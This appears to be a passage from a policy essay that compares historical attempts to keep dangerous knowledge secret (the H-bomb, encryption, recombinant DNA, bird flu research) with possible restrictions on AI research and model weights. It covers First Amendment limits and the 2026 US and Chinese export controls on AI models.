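One of the amateurs, a computer programmer called Charles Hansen, wrote an 18-page letter to a US senator describing what he believed the mechanism was, and sent copies to newspapers. On 16 September the *Press Connection*, a small daily in Madison, printed it. The government dropped its case against *The Progressive* the next day, because it could no longer claim that an order against one magazine would protect the secret. The appeal court therefore never decided whether the order had been lawful. Morland's article,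 which the dispute had made famous, appeared in the November issue.

The order delayed Morland's article by about six months. Bostrom and colleagues write that only four governments were thought to know the mechanism, but five had tested hydrogen bombs by 1968, so every country then able to build one already knew how. The main obstacle for other countries was that a hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off. There is no public evidence that the article helped any of them, though a government that had used it would be unlikely to say so.

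The case is also an example of the unilateralist's curse. Hundreds of weapons scientists had kept the secret for 28 years, but one journalist, one programmer and one newspaper were enough to make it public.

### Encryption as a weapon

The American government tried to restrict cryptography with export law. From the 1950s it classed encryption as a munition, alongside tanks and explosives, so exporting an encryption product required a licence. This caused little trouble while the buyers were mostly armies and embassies. In the 1970s banks began to need encryption too, and academics independently discovered public-key cryptography, which GCHQ had discovered in secret a few years earlier. By the 1990s anybody who shopped online needed encryption.

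At the time, American companies could generally export encryption software only if it used short keys, typically of 40 bits. There are about a trillion possible 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher searched them for the key to a message encrypted by the export version of the Netscape browser, and found it in eight days using about 120 ordinary workstations. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so at the same speed, a search for one of the 128-bit keys used in the American version would have taken about 3 × 10^26 times as long.

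Enthusiasts evaded the controls by spreading software over the internet and by exporting code in printed books. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away PGP, a strong encryption program for email, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but brought no charges. In 1994 the State Department decided that a textbook containing encryption code could be exported freely but a floppy disk with the same code could not. MIT Press published PGP's complete code as a book in 1995, and volunteers in Europe later scanned thousands of printed pages of a newer version and turned them back into a working program.

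The government loosened the controls under commercial and legal pressure. Software companies complained that foreign customers were buying elsewhere, and a federal court held in the Bernstein case that source code could count as speech. In 1996 the government moved authority over most commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, and in 2000 it lifted most restrictions on retail and freely published encryption software.

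The controls did have an effect. A foreign criminal or dissident who wanted strong encryption could get it from 1991, but millions of people who never thought about encryption used the weak version that came with their browser. If American intelligence agencies mainly wanted to read ordinary traffic, the controls may have served them well for most of a decade. But software still supported the weak versions after the controls ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into falling back on the old export-grade keys, which a rented computer could by then break in hours, and this exposed Americans as well as foreigners.

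### Gene splicing and Asilomar

Biologists have usually restricted experiments instead of information. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genes from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as making bacteria newly resistant to antibiotics or giving them genes from viruses that cause tumours in animals. The group feared that an altered microbe might escape and spread.

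About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that increased with the estimated risk. They would do riskier experiments in sealed laboratories, using bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They still ruled out a few experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for everyone it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as experience suggested the work was safer than people had feared.

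Scientists in the West seem largely to have observed the pause. It was short, few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of them depended on the same public funders. Genentech, the first company formed to exploit the technique, was not founded until 1976. The scientists also expected to resume their experiments soon, which they could not have expected under a permanent ban.

But the scientists at Asilomar were worried about accidents, and they deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists continued recombinant DNA research during the pause. The Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, which bans such weapons but has no provision for inspections, and soon afterwards set up a secret programme called Biopreparat. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, smallpox, plague and Marburg virus. President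 Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted the deception in 1992.

The Western pause gave the Soviet programme no information, and a few months' delay in California probably did little to help or hinder it. The Soviet government, which wanted weapons, was not part of the agreement under which more careful people restrained themselves. It used the same published methods and concealed what it did with them.

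### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The teams wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so, and which mutations health officials should watch for.

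In December a US biosecurity advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the methods and the details of the mutations. It hoped officials would pass the full versions to scientists who needed them, but no system existed for doing this. Nobody could agree on who would choose the recipients or how hundreds of people in many countries would keep the details confidential. Many scientists in the field already knew the outline, since Fouchier had presented his results at a conference in September.

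The board reversed itself in March 2012 after it saw revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government still insisted that Fouchier obtain an export licence before he sent his paper to an American journal. Both papers had appeared in full by June.

In January 2012 leading flu scientists announced a voluntary 60-day pause in the experiments, which they extended until the following January while governments drew up safety rules. The US government later suspended funding for this kind of work from 2014 to 2017. A funding pause is easy to enforce because officials can stop paying, but it restricts only researchers who take government money.

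The attempt to edit two finished papers therefore delayed their publication by about five months, and the agreement to pause research delayed further experiments by about a year. By the time a journal is considering a paper, its authors, reviewers and conference audiences already know the result, but nobody knows the result of an experiment that hasn't been done.

### How AI compares

Ord (2022) advises readers to treat the development of the atomic bomb as an account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land, not as a map. How closely that development resembles AI's depends mostly on three properties.

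| Field | Is a dangerous result easy to recognise? | Does it take a scarce material? | Does commerce depend on the knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Often | Yes, enriched uranium or plutonium | Hardly at all in 1940 |
| Encryption | Yes, but the dangerous kind is also the useful kind | No | Heavily by the 1990s |
| Gene splicing in 1974 | No, scientists were guessing | No | Not yet |
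| Bird flu experiments | Yes, once someone has done them | No, though samples and secure laboratories are hard to get | Very little |
| AI | Sometimes for a finished model, seldom for an idea | Chips for training, far fewer for use | Heavily |

Recognising danger in nuclear physics was harder than it looks today. Fermi and Niels Bohr both doubted in 1939 that anyone could build a bomb, and the Berkeley physicists published a step towards plutonium without realising it. But a small group of experts could read every fission paper and agree on most of them within weeks. AI reviewers would face many thousands of papers a year on methods with no obvious link to any particular harm. A committee like Breit's would almost certainly have approved the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, because it presented the transformer as a better way to translate between languages.

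A finished AI model is closer to the nuclear case, because testers can measure what it does. This favours restricting model weights over restricting papers.

Chips, like uranium, are physical and countable, but uranium proved less scarce than it first seemed. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium. Once other countries had a reason to look, they found more. Chip factories are much harder to build than mines, so a shortage of chips may last longer.

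AI is most like encryption in its commercial importance, and companies helped to defeat the controls on encryption. But AI companies can disclose less about their products. Two people who want to exchange encrypted messages both need the software, and customers came to trust methods that outsiders had examined in public. An AI company can sell answers without giving away the model or explaining how it works. Many AI companies therefore profit from secrecy, at least about their best models, and might accept rules that protected it. Companies that release open weights, and those that sell chips to the people who use them, would resist as the makers of encryption software did.

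The timing also differs, because Breit succeeded during a war, with scientists who had seen France collapse that month. Leading AI companies have already stopped publishing many of their methods for commercial reasons, so anyone who noticed a new gap in the journals would learn much less from it than Flerov did.

### The secrets nobody knows about

All these cases are well known, which makes them a biased sample. A secret usually becomes public when somebody leaks or rediscovers it, or when the people keeping it decide to reveal it, as GCHQ did in 1997.

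The bias can be large. Suppose governments and companies tried to keep 100 discoveries secret and succeeded with 60 of them. If historians hear about nine in ten of the failures but only one in ten of the successes, they will know of 36 failures and 6 successes. Secrecy will seem to have failed 86 per cent of the time, when it actually failed 40 per cent of the time.

Some failures also stay hidden. If Germany or the Soviet Union had stolen a result and never used it, the Americans might still believe that they had protected it. The Soviet Union largely kept Biopreparat, its biological weapons program, secret for well over a decade. During that time, Western governments that trusted the Biological Weapons Convention would have counted the treaty as a success for openness and good faith.

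After the war Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German project, blamed Bothe's measurement for the choice of heavy water. This story survived partly because it cleared Heisenberg and most of his colleagues of blame and gave advocates of secrecy their best example. Nobody recalculated the numbers for decades.

A fairer test would start from a list of secrets made at the time the secrecy was imposed. The US patent office has something close to such a list. It can order an inventor to keep an invention secret on national security grounds, and in recent years more than 5,000 such orders have been in force. A researcher with access to the files could pick orders from, say, 1980 and check how many of the inventions had appeared elsewhere, and how soon. The result would still need careful interpretation, since some inventions stay secret only because nobody else wants them.

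## Whether governments can restrict AI knowledge

The American patent office can order inventors to keep their inventions secret because they apply to it for patents, but AI researchers can post a paper online without asking any official. To keep such a paper secret, a government would have to forbid its publication. This is very hard in the United States because the First Amendment protects freedom of speech and the press. The government has much more freedom to control finished models, and even more to control chips.

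### Stopping research before publication

A prior restraint is a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before publication. American courts are more suspicious of it than of punishment after publication, because the public never hears what the government suppressed. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers continue publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

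*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark 2025) applies this test to a scheme for classifying AI research. Aaron Scher of MIRI supervised the paper, which MIRI calls a starting point for future work. Classifying a document does not by itself prevent a newspaper from printing it, as the Pentagon Papers showed. To block an AI paper, officials would have to learn of it before it was published and persuade a judge to forbid publication.

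In a nuclear case, the government can point to the damage a bomb does. In 2025, Mark saw no comparable demonstration for AI, and no clear precedent for suppressing speech because of a speculative danger, even an existential one. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 give the government's lawyers more evidence, at least about hacking. But a paper on a better training method would still cause harm only if somebody read it, obtained the chips, trained a model, and then misused the model or lost control of it. A judge might not call that damage direct or immediate. The only court to forbid publication of "born secret" information, in the *Progressive* case, was a trial court, and no higher court ruled on its order.

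The government could instead prosecute researchers after they publish. However, a trial may force prosecutors to reveal more of the secret, so officials often deal with leaks through internal discipline, such as taking away a security clearance. That penalty does not work on a university researcher who never had a clearance. The government can also attach conditions to research it funds, but the leading AI companies fund most of their own.

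A treaty like the one MIRI drafted would not remove the constitutional obstacle, because American courts do not let treaties override the Bill of Rights. The ban on publishing certain research would therefore be among the hardest parts of that treaty to enforce in the United States, one of the two countries that would lead it.

### Why licensing a model is easier to defend

A law could require developers to get a licence before they release a powerful model. If courts regarded the release as speech, this would still be a prior restraint, but of a kind they sometimes allow. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required safeguards for such systems. Mark lists four that a licensing law for AI might need:

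- clear standards for granting or refusing a licence
- a prompt decision
- the right to challenge the decision in court
- a duty on the government to justify a refusal

The government's burden would then depend mainly on what the law restricts.

| Measure | What the government would probably have to show |
|---|---|
| An order not to publish a research paper | Direct, immediate and irreparable damage |
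| A licence that depends on what a model says | A compelling interest, and a rule that restricts little more speech than necessary (strict scrutiny) |
| A licence that depends on what a model can do | An important interest, and a rule substantially related to it (intermediate scrutiny) |
| A limit on chip sales | A reasonable purpose |

The two kinds of licence can be hard to tell apart. A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon measures what the model can do, but testers judge that by reading its output. A court might therefore apply strict scrutiny.

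Mark thinks a carefully written law could survive even that. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping designated terrorist groups, even when the help was training in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that the groups were about to attack the United States. By analogy, it might be able to justify a licence by pointing to a future danger, though that would probably not be enough to justify blocking a research paper.

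Mark expects a court to accept the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons more readily than the danger of losing control of an AI system. A licensing law would therefore be easier to defend in court if it were meant to prevent misuse than if it were meant to guard against systems with unintended aims, although a general safety test could cover both.

### What *Bernstein* left open

Opponents of controls on AI models often cite *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a 1990s encryption case. The clearest account of it for this purpose is *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2024). Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused him permission to publish either its source code or his paper describing the method.

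Bernstein sued and won. The trial court held that the paper and the source code were speech, and that object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, was also protected. In 1999, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, also ruled for Bernstein, but on narrower grounds. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations, and it declined to rule on object code.

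The court then withdrew its opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. Before they ruled, the government settled and let Bernstein post his work. The withdrawn opinion is therefore not binding, though other judges have often cited it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

CounterPunch's *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech* (2026) argues from *Bernstein* that code is speech, AI models are code, and so the government may not control AI models. Each step has a flaw. The appeal court in that case addressed only source code, in an opinion it later withdrew. A model's weights are not source code. And the government may regulate speech if the regulation meets the right test. In 2001 another federal appeal court agreed that a program for decoding DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order against distributing it because the order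 targeted what the program did. In 2008 an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor argued that code is speech and lost.

### Whether weights are speech

Rozenshtein compares weights to object code. A programmer can read a short piece of source code and see what its author had in mind, but even an expert learns almost nothing by reading billions of weights and has to run the model or analyse it with other software. People exchange weights mainly to make a machine do something.

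*AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, published in 2024 on the law and national security website *Lawfare*, makes a similar argument about SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed. Its writers disagreed about whether the bill was good policy, but they agreed that model weights are almost never anybody's expression, since no human writes them or can read them. The bill would have restricted a model for what it enabled people to do. The writers thought that a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government, by contrast, would rightly fail in court.

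Scientists do learn from each other's model weights, however. Research on how models reach their answers often depends on having the weights, so a researcher who publishes an altered model may be sharing a finding as well as a tool. The legal scholar Orin Kerr answered a similar argument about source code by pointing out that handing somebody a padlock is an excellent way to explain how it works, and that if this made the padlock speech, nearly everything would be speech. His reply shows that usefulness to science is not enough by itself to make something speech, but it does not settle how a court should treat an object that people use both as a tool and as scientific evidence.

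Rozenshtein allows some exceptions. Restricting weights might violate the rights of people who need them to use a model, just as banning a video game could violate the rights of players. Somebody might also publish weights as a protest against regulation. Another article in Lawfare goes much further, arguing that language models are close to "pure speech" because they model expressive activity, and that rules on them should face strict scrutiny. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, advised the government in CDT (2024) that it might have to adapt its policies on open models to satisfy the First Amendment.

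The comparison with object code seems stronger for the ordinary release of a large commercial model. Mark reaches a similar conclusion about weights, but thinks the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train them, because people write, read and discuss those algorithms. If so, the government has the least power over the ideas and papers that could make a limit on computing power obsolete. Companies would have little reason to sue over restrictions on sharing methods they want to keep secret anyway.

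Congress does not have to wait for the courts to decide whether model weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unclear and proposes that any licensing system include First Amendment protections either way. Using the safeguards on Mark's list, such a law might name the tests a model must pass, give an agency thirty days to decide, and make the agency prove its case to a judge if it refuses. These safeguards would give the law a better chance of surviving if a court later held that weights were speech, and would still give developers some protection against arbitrary officials if it held otherwise.

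Court review takes time, and a model might become outdated during a long appeal. The government might also have to reveal in court how the model could help an attacker. Judges can hear this evidence in private, but outsiders then have less reason to trust the decision.

### What export controls can reach

Governments already use export controls to restrict the spread of technology. These controls require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical information abroad and, in some cases, to share them with a foreigner within the country. They work best when somebody owns the item and decides who receives it.

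| What a foreigner would receive | Whom the government can instruct | What limits the control |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Manufacturers and dealers | Smuggling, and chips for rent abroad |
| Unpublished weights | The developer that holds them | Theft |
| Use of a model over the internet | The developer | Users who hide where they come from |
| A colleague's know-how | The employer | Employees who resign and leave |
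| Published weights | Websites and companies at home | Copies in other countries |

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once weights are public, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. A rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025 reflected the same limit. It would have required a licence to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Published weights were exempt, so a developer could have avoided the requirement by publishing them. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

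Closing the gap would require applying export controls before a model is published. An article in Just Security objects that developers would then have to check the identity of everyone who wanted a copy, which would defeat the purpose of open access. The controls would also do little about domestic misuse, because export rules do not apply to an American criminal who downloads an American model.

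The first American export control on an AI model in use led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026. The Commerce Department's directive imposed a licence requirement that covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad.

The weights stayed on machines that Anthropic controlled, and it is debatable whether using a model remotely counts as an export. But the directive worked within hours because a single company could carry it out. The government could not have restricted an open-weight model this way once people had downloaded it.

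The directive also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) estimate in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading American laboratories were born abroad. They conclude that such a ban locks most of the laboratories' engineers out of their own best models. That probably overstates the effect, since many people born abroad have become American citizens. Even so, a ban that excluded a quarter of a safety team could delay fixing the weakness that prompted the ban.

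### American policy in 2026

American policy on powerful models changed several times during the year. On 2 June an executive order set up a voluntary review of models' hacking abilities in the 30 days before their release. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the order disclaimed any intention to license AI models. But ten days later the Commerce Department imposed its licence requirement on Anthropic. The department soon reversed its decision on Fable, but Graylin and Rosenwasser wrote on 1 July that the administration had extended the restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

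By October the administration had a broader framework, which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system. It was still unpublished on 13 October, and outsiders did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

If courts treated the framework as a licence for speech, its secrecy would be a serious weakness, because a developer cannot challenge standards it has not seen. The administration showed in June that it could cut off a model's users overnight, so it would be less convincing if it replied that companies cooperate voluntarily.

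The position of open weights is even less clear. In the summer, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", and SiliconANGLE reports that he was referring to the Chinese laboratories behind open-weight models. According to Lawfare, the debate also included making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Sanctions could cut a laboratory off from American customers and banks, and liability could persuade an American website to take a model down, but people who already had the weights could keep using them.

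Some governments have passed AI laws that do not depend on secrecy. California's frontier safety law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in 2027. Since August the European Union has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". Developers of these models must assess the risks, test how the models behave under attack and report serious incidents. These laws regulate what developers do, so they can make a release safer without restricting who may know how the model works. They have little effect on developers that do no business in the places that passed them.

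### China's draft export controls

In October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed changes to the list of technologies that need permission to be exported. Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the draft covers 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. They include advanced large models, chip designs, computing clusters, and AI agents for sensitive settings such as national defence.

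The draft applies to the core technologies of models trained on important Chinese data and to models that meet technical thresholds. According to Shivam, who cites the *South China Morning Post*, these thresholds include:

- 10^26 operations of computing
- two trillion or more parameters (another word for weights)
- a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards

The scope depends heavily on how the final rules combine these criteria. The rules would cover very few models if a model had to meet every criterion, but if one were enough, the ranking alone could bring in China's best models, even if their training fell well below the first threshold. Training DeepSeek-R1 took only about a twenty-fifth of that threshold.

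A ranking is a strange basis for a licence. A developer may not know a model's rank until others have tested it, which for an open-weight model often happens after release. A model can also drop out of the top ten because competitors have improved, even though it is as capable as before. One advantage of a ranking over a fixed computing threshold is that it still covers the leading models when better methods reduce the computing needed to train them.

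The ministry described the controls as targeted and limited. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, applications and direct connections to a developer's servers. Weights that are already public would be exempt, according to an analysis by Developers Digest that Shivam cites. The ministry also promised open-source AI "immediate clearance upon filing". Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, said it was unclear what this would mean in practice. The rule would give the government a record of open releases if clearance is automatic, and the power to stop them if officials can refuse a filing.

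The American directive of June and the Chinese draft have opposite gaps. The Commerce Department cut off use over the internet, while China would control only transfers of weights. The Chinese choice makes more sense for preventing misuse, because a developer can close a customer's account but cannot recall weights it has transferred. But if the draft automatically approves open-source releases, it would exempt transfers that nobody can reverse.

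The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. The final rules will determine which technologies need approval and how strictly officials apply the approval requirement to open models.

### Beijing's support for openness

The draft surprised people who had taken President Xi Jinping's speech in July as a promise of openness. He told an AI conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, noted in August that Xi then called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Chinese policy had long paired development with security, and Webster thought the government had not yet decided how to balance the two for open models.

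China gains a lot from open models. They show what its companies can do, draw foreign developers to Chinese technology and put pressure on American competitors' prices. They also suit companies short of chips, because users run the models on their own computers. Webster doubted that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to stop the releases, because it already watches the domestic internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He thought Beijing might stop them if a model could threaten Chinese computer networks.

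The Chinese government can stop a Chinese company from publishing model weights. It already requires developers to pass a security assessment and register a model before offering it to the Chinese public, and more than 700 large models had been registered by the end of 2025. Webster infers that officials did not consider the open releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. But they may not have examined the risk closely.

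In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke sees the October draft as a signal that Beijing can shut off the supply of open models but does not want to for now, and the draft is consistent with that reading. This offers some encouragement to foreign governments that hope China will restrain its most dangerous models. However, officials might use the same power to keep a strategic advantage by withholding a model from foreigners while Chinese agencies continue to use it.

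### A model published in one country and banned in another

Suppose a Chinese company publishes the weights of a model that can attack power grids, and the United States bans the model a week later. American officials can order American websites to delete it, order American cloud companies to stop running it, and fine businesses that build it into their products. They cannot order the Chinese company to do anything, though they can threaten it with sanctions.

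A ban on use by Americans might also face a constitutional challenge. The First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers, and in 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The government would reply that it was banning a tool for attacking power grids rather than an opinion. Given how courts have treated other software, this argument would probably succeed if officials had good evidence of what the model could do.

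The ban would still mostly affect legitimate users. Suppose 1,000 American companies and 20 criminal groups want to use the model, and the ban stops 95 per cent of the companies but only a quarter of the groups. It would stop 950 companies, some of which wanted the model for defence, and five criminal groups. Stopping those five may matter a great deal if each could have caused a blackout, but the ban would not have contained the model, because the other fifteen groups would still have it.

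The effect of having cloud companies check what their customers run would depend partly on the model's size. If the model needs a server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, many criminals will have to rent one, and the checks can hinder them, though they may then rent a server abroad or break into somebody else's. If the model runs on a laptop, criminals can use it without a cloud company.

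Altered copies are a further problem. Singapore's national model is built on Alibaba's Qwen, as is one published by the city government of Rio de Janeiro. If the banned model had been adapted in the same way, American officials would have to decide whether to ban the adapted versions too, and on what evidence. A thorough ban could put the United States in dispute with countries that had only adapted a free model. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines whether a ban on open-weight models could be implemented and how it would affect other countries' control over their own technology.

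An agreement between the United States and China would help most before the release. China could require the company to let testers from both governments examine the model, and could delay or forbid publication if they found it dangerous. A 90-day delay would give power grid operators in both countries time to prepare. After a release, neither government could retrieve privately held copies, but China could order the company to take down its own copy and stop improving the model, and police in both countries could share evidence about attackers.

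The agreement would also leave out developers in other countries, such as Mistral in France, and more countries may eventually have companies able to build such a model. Two governments can address most of the danger as long as very few countries have the chips and engineers for frontier training, but they would need more partners as training became cheaper.

Each government would also have to trust the other not to keep the forbidden model for itself. Each side would know at once if a company in the other country published the model, but a secret military copy would be much harder to detect. An agreement limited to public releases is therefore more realistic than one that forbids the models themselves, but it protects only against people who would have relied on a public release to get them.

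### Free speech and arbitrary power

The strongest civil-liberties objection concerns what officials might do with these powers. *Gov’t hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), from the free-speech newsletter The Eternally Radical Idea, compared the June directive to the internet shutdowns of repressive governments. It objected that the public didn't know the specific threat or the law the government was relying on, and that Anthropic now needed official approval to operate an "expressive" system. CounterPunch suspected that the government's real motive was revenge for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

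Nobody has proved that motive, but the objection requires only that officials could use a secret power with no stated standard in that way. Supporters of safety laws can reply that a better law, with published tests, written reasons and a quick appeal, would make it harder to single out one company while still letting officials stop a model that failed. The *Lawfare* defense of SB 1047 accepted that a regulator that deliberately set impossible standards would violate the Constitution.

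This reply works in court, but a court victory may come too late. A start-up that loses its main product for six months may go bankrupt before a judge rules in its favour. An open-weight developer faces this risk only before it publishes the weights, because afterwards the government has little left to threaten it with. This is one reason some civil libertarians like open weights and some security officials do not.

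CounterPunch advises AI companies to move to countries that promise to leave them alone. A large company would find this difficult, because it needs data centres, electricity, chips and engineers, and the United States could refuse to license the chips for export. A small group with a finished model could move much more easily. If one country adopts strict rules, the biggest developers may therefore stay while some of the others leave.

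### Other countries' right to decide

Countries that do not build frontier models also object that their hospitals, companies and ministries depend on systems that Washington or Beijing can cut off. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the June directive led foreign customers to distrust American AI. The day after the directive, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model anyone could download and run, whatever their nationality. Japan's Sakana promoted its own model as free from the risk of export controls.

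Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 long before the directive, so the directive can explain only the model's advertising. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026. Most of that rise must have other causes, such as price, since the directive was less than three weeks old when they wrote. OpenRouter's customers also like to switch between models, so they don't represent hospitals and ministries well.

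The article similarly argues that three years of American chip controls narrowed the gap between the United States and China by forcing China to become self-sufficient. The gap did narrow, but nobody knows how small it would be if China had been able to buy all the chips it wanted. Another article in Just Security argues more cautiously that export controls may gain time but cannot determine who leads in AI once models and methods spread worldwide.

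The October draft makes Chinese models a less reliable way to escape this dependence. A country that has downloaded Qwen can keep using it, but Beijing may decide whether the country gets the next version. Only a country that can train its own models or choose among several suppliers is largely independent of both governments.

People who fear a catastrophe can answer that a country also infringes on its neighbours' sovereignty when it lets its companies publish a dangerous model, because it imposes a risk they never agreed to. This is a fair reason to restrict the few models that could do serious damage abroad, but a much weaker reason to cut off foreign hospitals from a model that Americans may still use, as the June directive was meant to do. Other governments would have more reason to accept a restriction if they could see the test results behind it and if it applied equally to users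 in the country that imposed it.
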